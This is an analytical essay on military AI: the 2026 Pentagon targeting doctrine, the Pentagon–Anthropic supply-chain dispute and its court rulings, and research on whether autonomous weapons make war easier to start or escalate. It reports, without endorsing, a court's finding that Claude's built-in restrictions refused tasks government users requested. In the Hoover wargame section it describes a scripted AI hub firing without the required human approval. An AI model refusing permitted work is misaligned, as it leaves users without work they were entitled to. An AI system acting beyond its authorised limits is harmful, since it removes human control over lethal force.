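In April 2026 the US armed forces approved a new edition of their targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. They did not release it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

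The word "require" makes this a claim that removing the human decision may become necessary, but it is a forecast and does not identify a present need. The argument from speed is good for missile defence and much weaker for most other targets. A rival's progress in AI creates a need only if the rival's weapons would win engagements that an American force would lose by waiting for a person. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them.

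A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". However, the American submission of 2024 cited Aegis and Patriot as weapons that select and engage targets. Both statements can be true if "AI technologies" excludes older automatic systems that follow fixed rules, but then the official's assurance covers only some of the United States' autonomous weapons.

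The Pentagon's internal guidelines offer limited reassurance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises its October findings. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six principles the department set out in 2021. But four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a standard of "appropriate" judgment depends heavily on staff who can work out what is appropriate.

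The US Defense Department is building an organisation to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also argued about autonomous weapons with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to Anthropic's court filing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses".

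In January 2026 Hegseth made this demand general policy. In a memo, he announced that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force and told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Under a contract that allows "any lawful use", the department decides which uses it needs and has to show the supplier only that they are legal. The phrase also permits more than the department's own policy, because Directive 3000.09 is an internal instruction that the department can rewrite. A contract limited only by law would let the military use Claude in any autonomous weapon the law allowed, even if the department later relaxed the directive. Anthropic's exclusion, by contrast, could have kept Claude out of lawful weapons, perhaps including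 some that would protect soldiers or civilians.

Negotiations broke down in February. Trump told federal agencies on social media to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. On 4 March Hegseth sent Anthropic formal notices under two laws. One excludes a company from Pentagon contracts for military information systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can also lead to exclusion from civilian government contracts. According to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, Congress meant such laws to protect military systems from enemy sabotage, and the government had never publicly used them against an American company.

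Anthropic sued over each designation separately. It argued that the government was violating its right to free speech by punishing it for its views on AI safety, and had given it no chance to contest the label beforehand. It also pointed out that the military had praised Claude. The company said it had refused the two uses over safety and ethical concerns.

The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic would not accept a contract term, regardless of the company's opinions. The Justice Department argued that if Anthropic could restrict Claude, commanders would not know what Claude would do, and military systems might stop working during an operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

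These arguments appeal to national security and command authority. According to the accounts of the case, the government did not try to prove that it needed an autonomous weapon for a particular mission, or that only Claude could run one. OpenAI's agreement suggests the department had at least one other supplier.

### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California temporarily blocked one of the designations on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She wrote that the government's "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing its critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Lin found no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a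 real fear of sabotage.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department may still decide that Anthropic's terms make Claude unsuitable and choose another supplier. However, the department may not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company. Axios expected the government to appeal.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model had already stopped it from doing tasks that government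 users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a threat to national security.

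The two courts applied different laws. Lin asked whether the government really feared sabotage, while the Washington majority, according to Anthropic's petition, held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, an honest restriction can be as risky as a hidden one, because either could stop the software from working when a commander needs it.

Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful, whether the United States needs them, or whether Claude is reliable enough to run one. The majority's concern about a system that fails to engage comes closest to a military need, but that need is for dependable software. The concern applies equally to a weapon that fires only after a person has approved the target, since the model could refuse its task there too.

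At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That is a good reason to worry about restrictions hidden in a model, but an equally good reason to hesitate before letting the model choose targets, because a commander must foresee what a weapon will do to judge whether using it is lawful.

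The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider on 13 October, and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

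The president has also addressed the Pentagon's worry that a supplier might switch off a system in the middle of an operation. His June memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has already deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The rule leaves open whether a supplier may refuse, before signing a contract, to let its model run an autonomous weapon.

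### Britain considers dropping the human choice

In mid-2026, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that a person always choose the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes one official's explanation to the *Financial Times*: "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. Semafor does not report that ministers had decided anything.

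The official's remark is about competition more than law. British forces must observe distinction, proportionality and precautions even if their enemy is indifferent to civilians. But no treaty expressly requires a person to choose each target, so Britain can drop that requirement if it is only national policy. The official does not address whether Britain needs to drop it, which depends on how little time its forces have to decide. Semafor also reports a more cautious view from a senior American special operations officer, who wants troops to make sure that AI attacks only what they intend it to.

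Lifting the requirement might not contradict what Britain told the United Nations in 2024. Britain said that it had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop them, and believed that no state should. It also promised "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States avoids. But it defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that operates without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. Suppose a trained British commander sends a drone to search a particular wood for rocket launchers, limits the flight to 20 minutes and remains accountable for the result. The drone finds a launcher and destroys it without further human approval. It is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but Britain could say that the commander's involvement suited the context and that the drone was therefore not fully autonomous.

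## Whether weapons without crews make war easier to start

A government that sends machines to fight risks fewer of its own soldiers. Critics fear that it will therefore use force more readily, and states raised the same concern with the UN Secretary-General in 2024. Better compliance with the law of war would not remove this danger, because that law does not govern the decision to go to war.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war does. Its argument from there has four steps.

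1. Machines replace soldiers, so the side that uses them loses fewer people.
2. Fewer dead soldiers mean less political opposition at home.
3. Leaders become more willing to use force.
4. Wars become more frequent or last longer.

Critics of autonomous weapons expect the effect of removing crews to depend on the opponent. A government could invade a much weaker state without facing public anger over its own casualties. Between major powers, the weapons would encourage small clashes that might grow into larger ones. Even if each war killed fewer people, the total could rise, since three wars that kill 400 people each cause more deaths than one that kills 1,000. Better technology would not reduce the risk, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

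Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue for these steps but do not test them. The first is clearly true of drones whose pilots sit on another continent, but less true of those flown by Ukrainian crews within range of enemy fire. Experiments give mixed support to the second. Governments' use of drones provides some evidence for the third, but there is very little for the fourth unless brief incidents count as wars.

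### What cheaper war does to bargaining

Political scientists often think of war as the alternative to a negotiated settlement. Two states want the same thing, either can fight for it, and both would lose something by fighting. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, use the term "bargaining range" for the settlements both sides would prefer to war.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 units and each holds half. One of them, the potential attacker, has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and the winner would take everything. If war would cost the attacker 15 units, it can expect to end up with:

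0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45

This is less than the 50 it already has, so it holds back. Now suppose that machines reduce its cost to 5:

0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55

War has become better than the status quo, so the attacker demands a larger share.

The two sides can still avoid war after the demand. The defender has a 0.4 chance of winning, and if its losses from fighting would be 10 units, it can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. It would therefore rather let the attacker have anything up to 70 than fight. When the attacker's losses from war were 15, both sides preferred any division that gave the attacker between 45 and 70, which included the existing 50. Once the weapons reduce those losses, the range is 55 to 70. If the defender gives up 10 units of territory, the attacker has 60, the defender has 40, and both do better than they would by fighting.

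In this example, where the stakes are worth 100, weapons without crews also narrow the bargaining range from 25 units to 15, because its width equals the two sides' combined costs of war. This matters when the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the attacker wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 0.8, while the defender still puts it at 0.6. If war costs the attacker 15, it expects 65 from fighting, and the defender will concede up to 70, so a deal is still possible. If war costs the attacker only 5, it expects 75, which is more than the defender will concede, so the same overconfidence rules out a deal.

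These numbers are invented, and the model treats each state as a single decision-maker that carefully compares gains and losses. How much autonomous weapons reduce leaders' reluctance to go to war depends on how much casualties matter to those leaders.

### Public support for drone strikes

Researchers have studied this question by asking people about remotely piloted drones. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans in early 2015 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and it had one of four purposes: fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings or protecting a government from violent overthrow. About 300 randomly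 assigned participants read each of the 12 versions.

Participants supported drone strikes more than ground attacks, whatever the purpose. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the purpose was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small, and average support always fell between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve". The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women. An effect of that size could create a majority for war if the public were closely divided, but it would rarely do so if most people were clearly opposed.

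Even this estimate may be too high. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that governments choose weapons to suit the conflict. People who learn that a government is sending drones may therefore draw conclusions about the war itself, as well as about the risk to soldiers. In three new experiments, they led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two. This is a serious problem for the second step of the argument, and it undercuts the result of the earlier study, which Walsh co-wrote.

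The 2018 book also tested whether drones create a *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. About 1,150 people read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Some read that alternatives to American intervention, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, would probably work, and others read that they probably would not. Good alternatives made people 10 to 20 percent less likely to support the attack, and the effect was similar for drones, aircraft and ground troops. If drones made force seem to have no consequences, the alternatives should not have mattered to people who read about a drone strike.

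The result is reassuring, but the alternatives in the story were other ways of fighting the same battle. Participants did not choose between a war fought by machines and a diplomatic compromise.

A government that loses no soldiers may still face opposition if its machines kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke found that participants worried more about foreign civilians when no American soldiers were at risk. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes another study in which civilian harm was the strongest reason for opposing a strike, and many people would accept a lower chance of success in return for fewer casualties.

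Participants in all these studies answered questions about a single planned attack, so the results cannot show how opinion would change over years of fighting without casualties. Public support for the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties mounted, and that pressure to stop might never build up if a government fought with machines. Leaders can also ignore public opinion, at least until the next election.

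### How governments have used drones

What governments have done is better evidence of leaders' willingness to use force than surveys of the public. Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008 on a platform of winding down the large American troop deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan, then expanded his predecessor's drone strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere. This fits the third step of the argument, but it is hard to know what Obama would have done without drones. Some strikes may have replaced raids or bombing by piloted aircraft, while others hit targets that the United States would otherwise have left alone, and only these lower the threshold for conflict.

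Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, thinks drones make governments use force more often. But in *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he also argues that clashes involving drones are less likely to grow into larger conflicts than similar clashes involving crews. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) gives a recent example. Russia has frequently flown drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically try to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Governments seem to find it easier to send an aircraft across a border, and to fire at one, when it has no crew. This leads to more incidents, but so far they have not led to a war between Russia and NATO.

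Such incidents might stay small because a government may be less inclined to retaliate for a lost machine than for a lost crew. To test this, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American surveillance aircraft flying over a neighbouring ally. Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

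None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the other teams did. Members of one drone team agreed that they were "not going to war over a Predator". The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

Seven teams are very few, but the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the teams would have chosen strikes regardless of the aircraft, there is a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed plane to exactly those three. The teams with a crewed plane were also responding to four deaths, which is a bigger problem than the small number of teams. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers using a similar story in which the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. On average, the officers wanted a stronger response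 to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to that of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

Russia's behaviour in 2015 followed the same pattern. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Restraint after a lost drone has limits. Some drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft, and one threatened to use force if it lost another drone. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, especially from a state with few drones. In a separate wargame, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they did not expect retaliation, so restraint after one incident may encourage the next.

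The participants were American military personnel, who might respond differently from elected leaders or officials in other countries. More importantly for autonomous weapons, the aircraft they lost was unarmed. The experiments show how people react when an enemy destroys their machine, but not how they would react if an enemy's machine killed their soldiers or civilians. The fact that the attacker risked nobody gives a government no obvious reason to forgive such an attack.

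### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

In June 2019 an Iranian missile brought down an RQ-4A Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. U.S. Central Command (2019) said the drone was in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz, but Iran said it was over Iranian territory.

President Trump suspected that somebody "loose and stupid" had fired by mistake, and said it made a "big, big difference" that the aircraft had no crew, according to MPR News' *Trump says, 'You'll soon find out' if U.S. will strike* (2019). But Iran's Revolutionary Guard called the attack "a clear message" to America.

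The United States then prepared to strike three sites, which a chronology by USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, identifies as radar and missile batteries. Trump wrote on Twitter that he had stopped the operation ten minutes before the strike because a general had told him it would kill 150 people, which he called disproportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. An official said planes were already in the air, but Trump denied this and said he had not given final approval, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). The United States later retaliated with a cyberattack.

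The episode supports Lin-Greenberg's argument that leaders can avoid escalation more easily when they lose a machine rather than a crew, since Trump cited the fact that the drone was unmanned as his reason for calling off the retaliatory strike. If the missile had killed an American crew, he would have found it much harder to call the 150 expected Iranian deaths disproportionate.

The drone may also have made the Iranian attack more likely. According to WOAI (2019), Iran said it had chosen not to shoot down a US Navy plane flying nearby with 35 people aboard. If that is true, the lack of a crew made Iran more willing to fire and the United States less willing to retaliate.

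One case cannot show how much the missing crew mattered. Trump had long opposed getting drawn into a war in the Middle East, as Fortune (2019) noted, and might have cancelled the strike anyway. He also suspected the shootdown was a mistake, which would have been a reason for restraint even if the plane had carried a crew. His explanation came after the decision and made him look humane. By his own account, the loss of an uncrewed aircraft still brought the United States within minutes of attacking Iran.

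### Whether cheap threats are believable

Cheaper weapons might also prevent wars by making threats more effective, since a state that believes a threat may give way without a fight. But according to a long-standing theory of deterrence, the most believable threats are expensive or dangerous to make, because a government that is bluffing will not want to spend the money or take the risk. Moving 50,000 soldiers to a border is both expensive and dangerous, so it suggests that a government is serious. Sending drones is a weaker signal on this theory, because even a government that cares little about the dispute can afford it.

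Zegart (2014) questioned this theory and argued that cheap threats could work better than sending troops. For a later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. Zegart argues there that a government can sustain a cheap campaign for a long time, and that precise weapons make punishment more certain.

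The bargaining model helps explain why this could be right. When war costs the attacker 15, its threat to fight for more territory is a bluff, because it would expect to end up with 45 instead of 50. When war costs only 5, it would gain by fighting, so the defender has reason to believe the threat. However, even a defender who believes the attacker would send drones may doubt that it would send an army if the drones failed. If the defender thinks it can survive the drones, it may refuse to give way, and the attacker must then back down or start the larger war it hoped to avoid.

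Zegart's survey shows what officers think is credible, which is weaker evidence than a record of governments giving in to threats. Even if threats to use uncrewed weapons work, leaders may make more of them, including some against states that refuse to concede. The number of wars could then rise even though each threat was more likely to succeed.

### When cheap weapons help the defender

Autonomous weapons could also make war less attractive if they strengthen the defender. In the earlier example, the attacker was tempted when it had a 0.6 chance of winning at a cost of 5. If the defender bought cheap weapons that reduced this chance to 0.5, the attacker could expect only 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 from war and would again prefer to keep its 50. The defender's weapons could also deter the attacker by destroying enough of its machines to raise its costs again.

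Drones may deter attacks through surveillance alone. Lin-Greenberg describes a theory of "deterrence by detection", which Mahnken, Sharp and Kim proposed in 2020. Drones that spot enemy troops massing near a border give the defender time to move its own forces, so the enemy can't expect to surprise it. They also give the defender better information about the enemy's plans, which reduces the risk of war through miscalculation.

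Jason Lyall suggested in the same year that drones could instead restart frozen conflicts, in which fighting has stopped but the dispute continues. A state that lacked the strength to break a stalemate might now do so by combining cheap drones with its other forces. Both effects are plausible, and the same weapon could produce either. A short-range interceptor that destroys incoming drones mostly helps a defender, while a drone that can hunt supply trucks 100 miles behind the front also helps an invader. A state that buys arms cannot easily prove to a suspicious neighbour how it intends to use them.

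A lower threshold can also do good, because a government's reluctance to risk soldiers can prevent a justified intervention as well as an unjustified war. Walsh and Schulzke note that safer weapons might persuade governments to stop mass killings abroad that they would otherwise ignore. Their experiments give little reason to expect this, since humanitarian missions had the least support of the four purposes.

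### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

Nearly all this evidence comes from drones that people fly by remote control. Walsh and Schulzke point out that a pilot on another continent is already safe, so letting the drone choose its own targets adds no further protection. For this kind of aircraft, removing the crew accounted for most of the effect on casualties, and banning autonomous targeting would not reverse that effect.

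Autonomy can reduce casualties further where crews have to work near the front or jamming defeats remote control. The largest change would come from machines that replace infantry. Drones can bomb a country, but occupying it has so far required soldiers, which makes occupation politically difficult. Machines that could seize and hold territory would remove much of that difficulty. The drone experiments compared ways of making a limited attack and did not test whether people would support an invasion by robots, so they may underestimate the danger that most worries Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

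The public is warier of autonomous weapons than of other military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries on six military uses of AI, and lethal attacks without human oversight had the least support in every country. Opposition was not overwhelming, though, since average support fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. A leader might save soldiers' lives by using these weapons and still lose some public approval for choosing them.

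Public opinion also depends on how governments present the weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2015 American experiment in which 61% supported autonomous weapons that protected soldiers and were more effective than the alternatives, while 41% supported them for offensive use when they were no more effective. Because the two scenarios differed in effectiveness as well as purpose, the gap does not show how much protecting soldiers mattered to people. Support also rose when the researchers called the weapons necessary and said that other countries or violent groups were developing them. A claim of military necessity can therefore help win public approval, whether or not it is true.

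More recent experiments concern mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China information about the risks of targeting errors. The information affected support similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked Americans about a strike that killed civilians by mistake. The more autonomous the system was, the less they blamed its military operator. If leaders also escaped blame, autonomy would make using force less politically risky even where it saved no soldiers. But the blame experiment covered only operators, and voters might instead blame the president who approved the weapon.

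Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to keep a meaningful human presence on the battlefield alongside their machines, partly so that aggressors still suffer casualties. This would preserve the restraint that casualties provide, but it would also require governments to expose soldiers to dangers they could avoid by sending machines instead. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and did not choose to be invaded, would lose a great deal by accepting such a rule, and the governments that most need restraining would have the least reason to follow it.

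## How machines reacting to machines could widen a conflict

A leader's fear of casualties cannot prevent fighting that the leader did not choose. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how fighting could start or spread this way. In their scenario, two hostile states station autonomous weapons close together during a crisis, one side's software misclassifies something harmless as an attack, and the weapons fire at each other before anybody can intervene. Such escalation would be unintended even if the software had worked as planned.

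No publicly documented conflict has started through machines reacting to machines. The case for taking the danger seriously is based on reasoning, wargames, a stock market crash and some accidents with air defences.

### From a false alarm to a battle

Suppose two navies face each other across a strait, each behind a screen of armed drone boats. A false alarm would become a battle only if several things went wrong one after another.

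A sensor must first produce a reading that looks like an attack. Altmann and Sauer's examples are sun glint that software mistakes for a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, and a simple malfunction. Adding a different type of sensor would catch many of these errors, since glint that fools a camera does not show up on radar as a fast-moving object. It would help less with a sudden move. If a boat turns sharply, both sensors can detect the turn correctly and the software can still misinterpret it.

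For a false alarm to widen the conflict, the software must also be allowed to attack the supposed source. A system that may only intercept rockets will waste ammunition on one that isn't there, but it will probably hit nobody. The danger is much greater if it may also attack the boat that supposedly fired, and Altmann and Sauer note that some existing defences already target the source of incoming fire. A person who had to approve return fire could prevent the escalation at this point, given enough time and some evidence besides the system's own output.

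Next, the other navy's boats must detect the shot, be close enough to return fire and be authorised to do so without human approval. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism does not work if only one side has autonomous weapons. Distance can also prevent it. If the boats' weapons have a range of 2 kilometres and both navies keep their boats 5 kilometres apart, the first shot cannot reach the other navy's boats.

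For the conflict to widen this way, officers must also learn of the exchange too late to stop it. With a working radio link they might see the first shot within seconds, but if the link is jammed they might know nothing until boats fail to return. A boat that stops firing after two shots until somebody renews its permission would limit the damage even when nobody is watching.

At this point the two navies have lost some machines. The clash becomes a wider war only if their governments retaliate once they know what happened. Lin-Greenberg's experiments on drone losses suggest that governments would find it easier to hold back if nobody had died.

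### Whether the exchange dies out or grows

A simple calculation shows why the rules for returning fire matter so much. Suppose each shot provokes, on average, two shots from the other side. After the first shot and five rounds of replies, the boats have fired:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 shots

If the boats often hold fire, so that each shot provokes only half a shot on average, the exchange ends after about two shots in total.

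One side's restraint can be enough to end the exchange. Suppose the navy whose boat fired by mistake allows an average of only 0.4 shots in reply to each shot it receives, while its opponent still fires two. Each full cycle is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as large as the one before, so the firing dies out after an average of about 15 shots. This works only if the opponent's boats are reacting to fire. If they have orders to destroy everything in front of them, restraint will not stop them.

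The time an officer has to act depends on distance as well as on computer speed. Small drones flying at 50 metres a second between boats 500 metres apart arrive in 10 seconds, so five rounds of replies take less than a minute. Missiles flying at 300 metres a second between ships 40 kilometres apart take more than two minutes each, so the same five rounds take about 11 minutes, which could give an officer considerable time to act.

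But this assumes that each ship fires only after it is hit. A ship that detects a launch may fire at once, before its own missiles can be destroyed, which Altmann and Sauer call a "use-them-or-lose-them situation". Both fleets could then fire all their missiles within seconds, long before the first one arrived. When fleets are far apart, whether software is allowed to fire on warning of an attack matters more than how fast it can process information.

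### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. Trading programs were responding to one another's moves without human intervention. A program that sells when prices fall pushes them down further, which gives other programs a reason to sell. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official cited in Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), used the crash to explain the danger of a "flash war".

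Simple programs can produce such a spiral without malfunctioning. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon, according to Altmann and Sauer. Two rules could do this, and each might look reasonable to the seller who wrote it. If one program always charges 25% more than its rival, and the rival always matches it, a $100 book passes $20 million after 55 rounds.

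Like these programs, autonomous weapons could act quickly and follow separate rules that interact. Their interactions may be even harder to foresee, because enemy navies won't test their software together. Each navy can test its boats against a guess at how the other side's boats behave, but the two sides' actual software would first interact during a crisis.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply, and these stopped the crash from spreading further. Altmann and Sauer stress that an exchange has an authority that can enforce its rules on everybody, while two hostile states do not. On the other hand, a trading program can send orders almost without limit, but a drone boat has to get within range and eventually runs out of ammunition. Cyberattacks and jamming are more like trading, since they have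 little or no distance to cover.

The damage is also harder to undo. Share prices recovered within the hour, but a sunken ship and its crew do not.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes the best-known wargame of such a crisis. The players fought a future conflict in East Asia, with China on one side and the United States and its allies, including Japan and South Korea, on the other. All sides had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems.

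According to Junichi Fukuda's move-by-move account for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and exposed machines to danger. China, on the other side, left many decisions to AI but had more people aboard its vessels because it had been slower to modernise them.

The game began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but it had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

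China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the Americans, who could see no point in it. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

Nobody had died in the game up to this point. Japan and the United States then decided that China had gone too far, and they sank a crewed submarine. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The attack caused casualties and forced the fleets to withdraw out of range, and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

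RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda puts more weight on misunderstanding and on how readily each side attacked uncrewed machines. In Fukuda's account, people made the decision that caused the first deaths, after a series of provocations that they had time to discuss. This suggests that autonomy can widen a war slowly as well as in seconds, if an AI recommends moves that the enemy cannot interpret and losses of uncrewed machines build up until somebody attacks a crew.

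RAND inferred from a wargame that escalation is least likely when people decide and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. People can reconsider, and losing a machine gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a person. But the safer combination had a military disadvantage. Japan and the United States, which used it, spent much of the game responding to China. Commanders who fear losing the initiative may therefore reject it.

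RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends more wargames. Fukuda adds that a game's outcome depends on who plays it, so nobody can be certain that China and the United States would act this way. There was no matching game with ordinary forces, so we cannot tell how much of the escalation was due to autonomy. For example, an aggressive Chinese team might have started a submarine campaign without a computer's advice.

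### Crises that begin with a misfire

A larger experiment studied what people do after an autonomous weapon has gone wrong. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 people with experience in national security, government or related research into 48 teams, which advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. An American carrier group with a new AI-enabled weapon faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they varied how well its crew was trained.

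The president then used the weapon regardless of what a team recommended, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. Some teams learned that China wanted to escalate, and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo.

China's attitude changed what the teams did. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on the teams' choices before the misfire, including the rules they set for using the weapon. This is worrying if it means that officials pay little attention to a weapon's reliability, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. After the misfire, about 94% of the teams that had started aggressively were aggressive, compared with 65% of those that had started with restraint. Every team faced a misfire, so these figures do not show how much the misfire contributed to the teams' aggression, or whether a human gunner's mistake would have had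 different results.

In the autumn of 2025, Keating played a Chinese military leader in a later game at Stanford's Hoover Institution. A naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The hub had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group, including Keating's, allowed it to run only if a person gave the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the story, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel anyway and killed several people.

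The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence of how often such malfunctions would happen. But it illustrates that requiring approval in software does not physically prevent a weapon from firing. Even a system that is 95% accurate is likely to make a mistake if it judges enough objects. If it judges 20 approaching objects and has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

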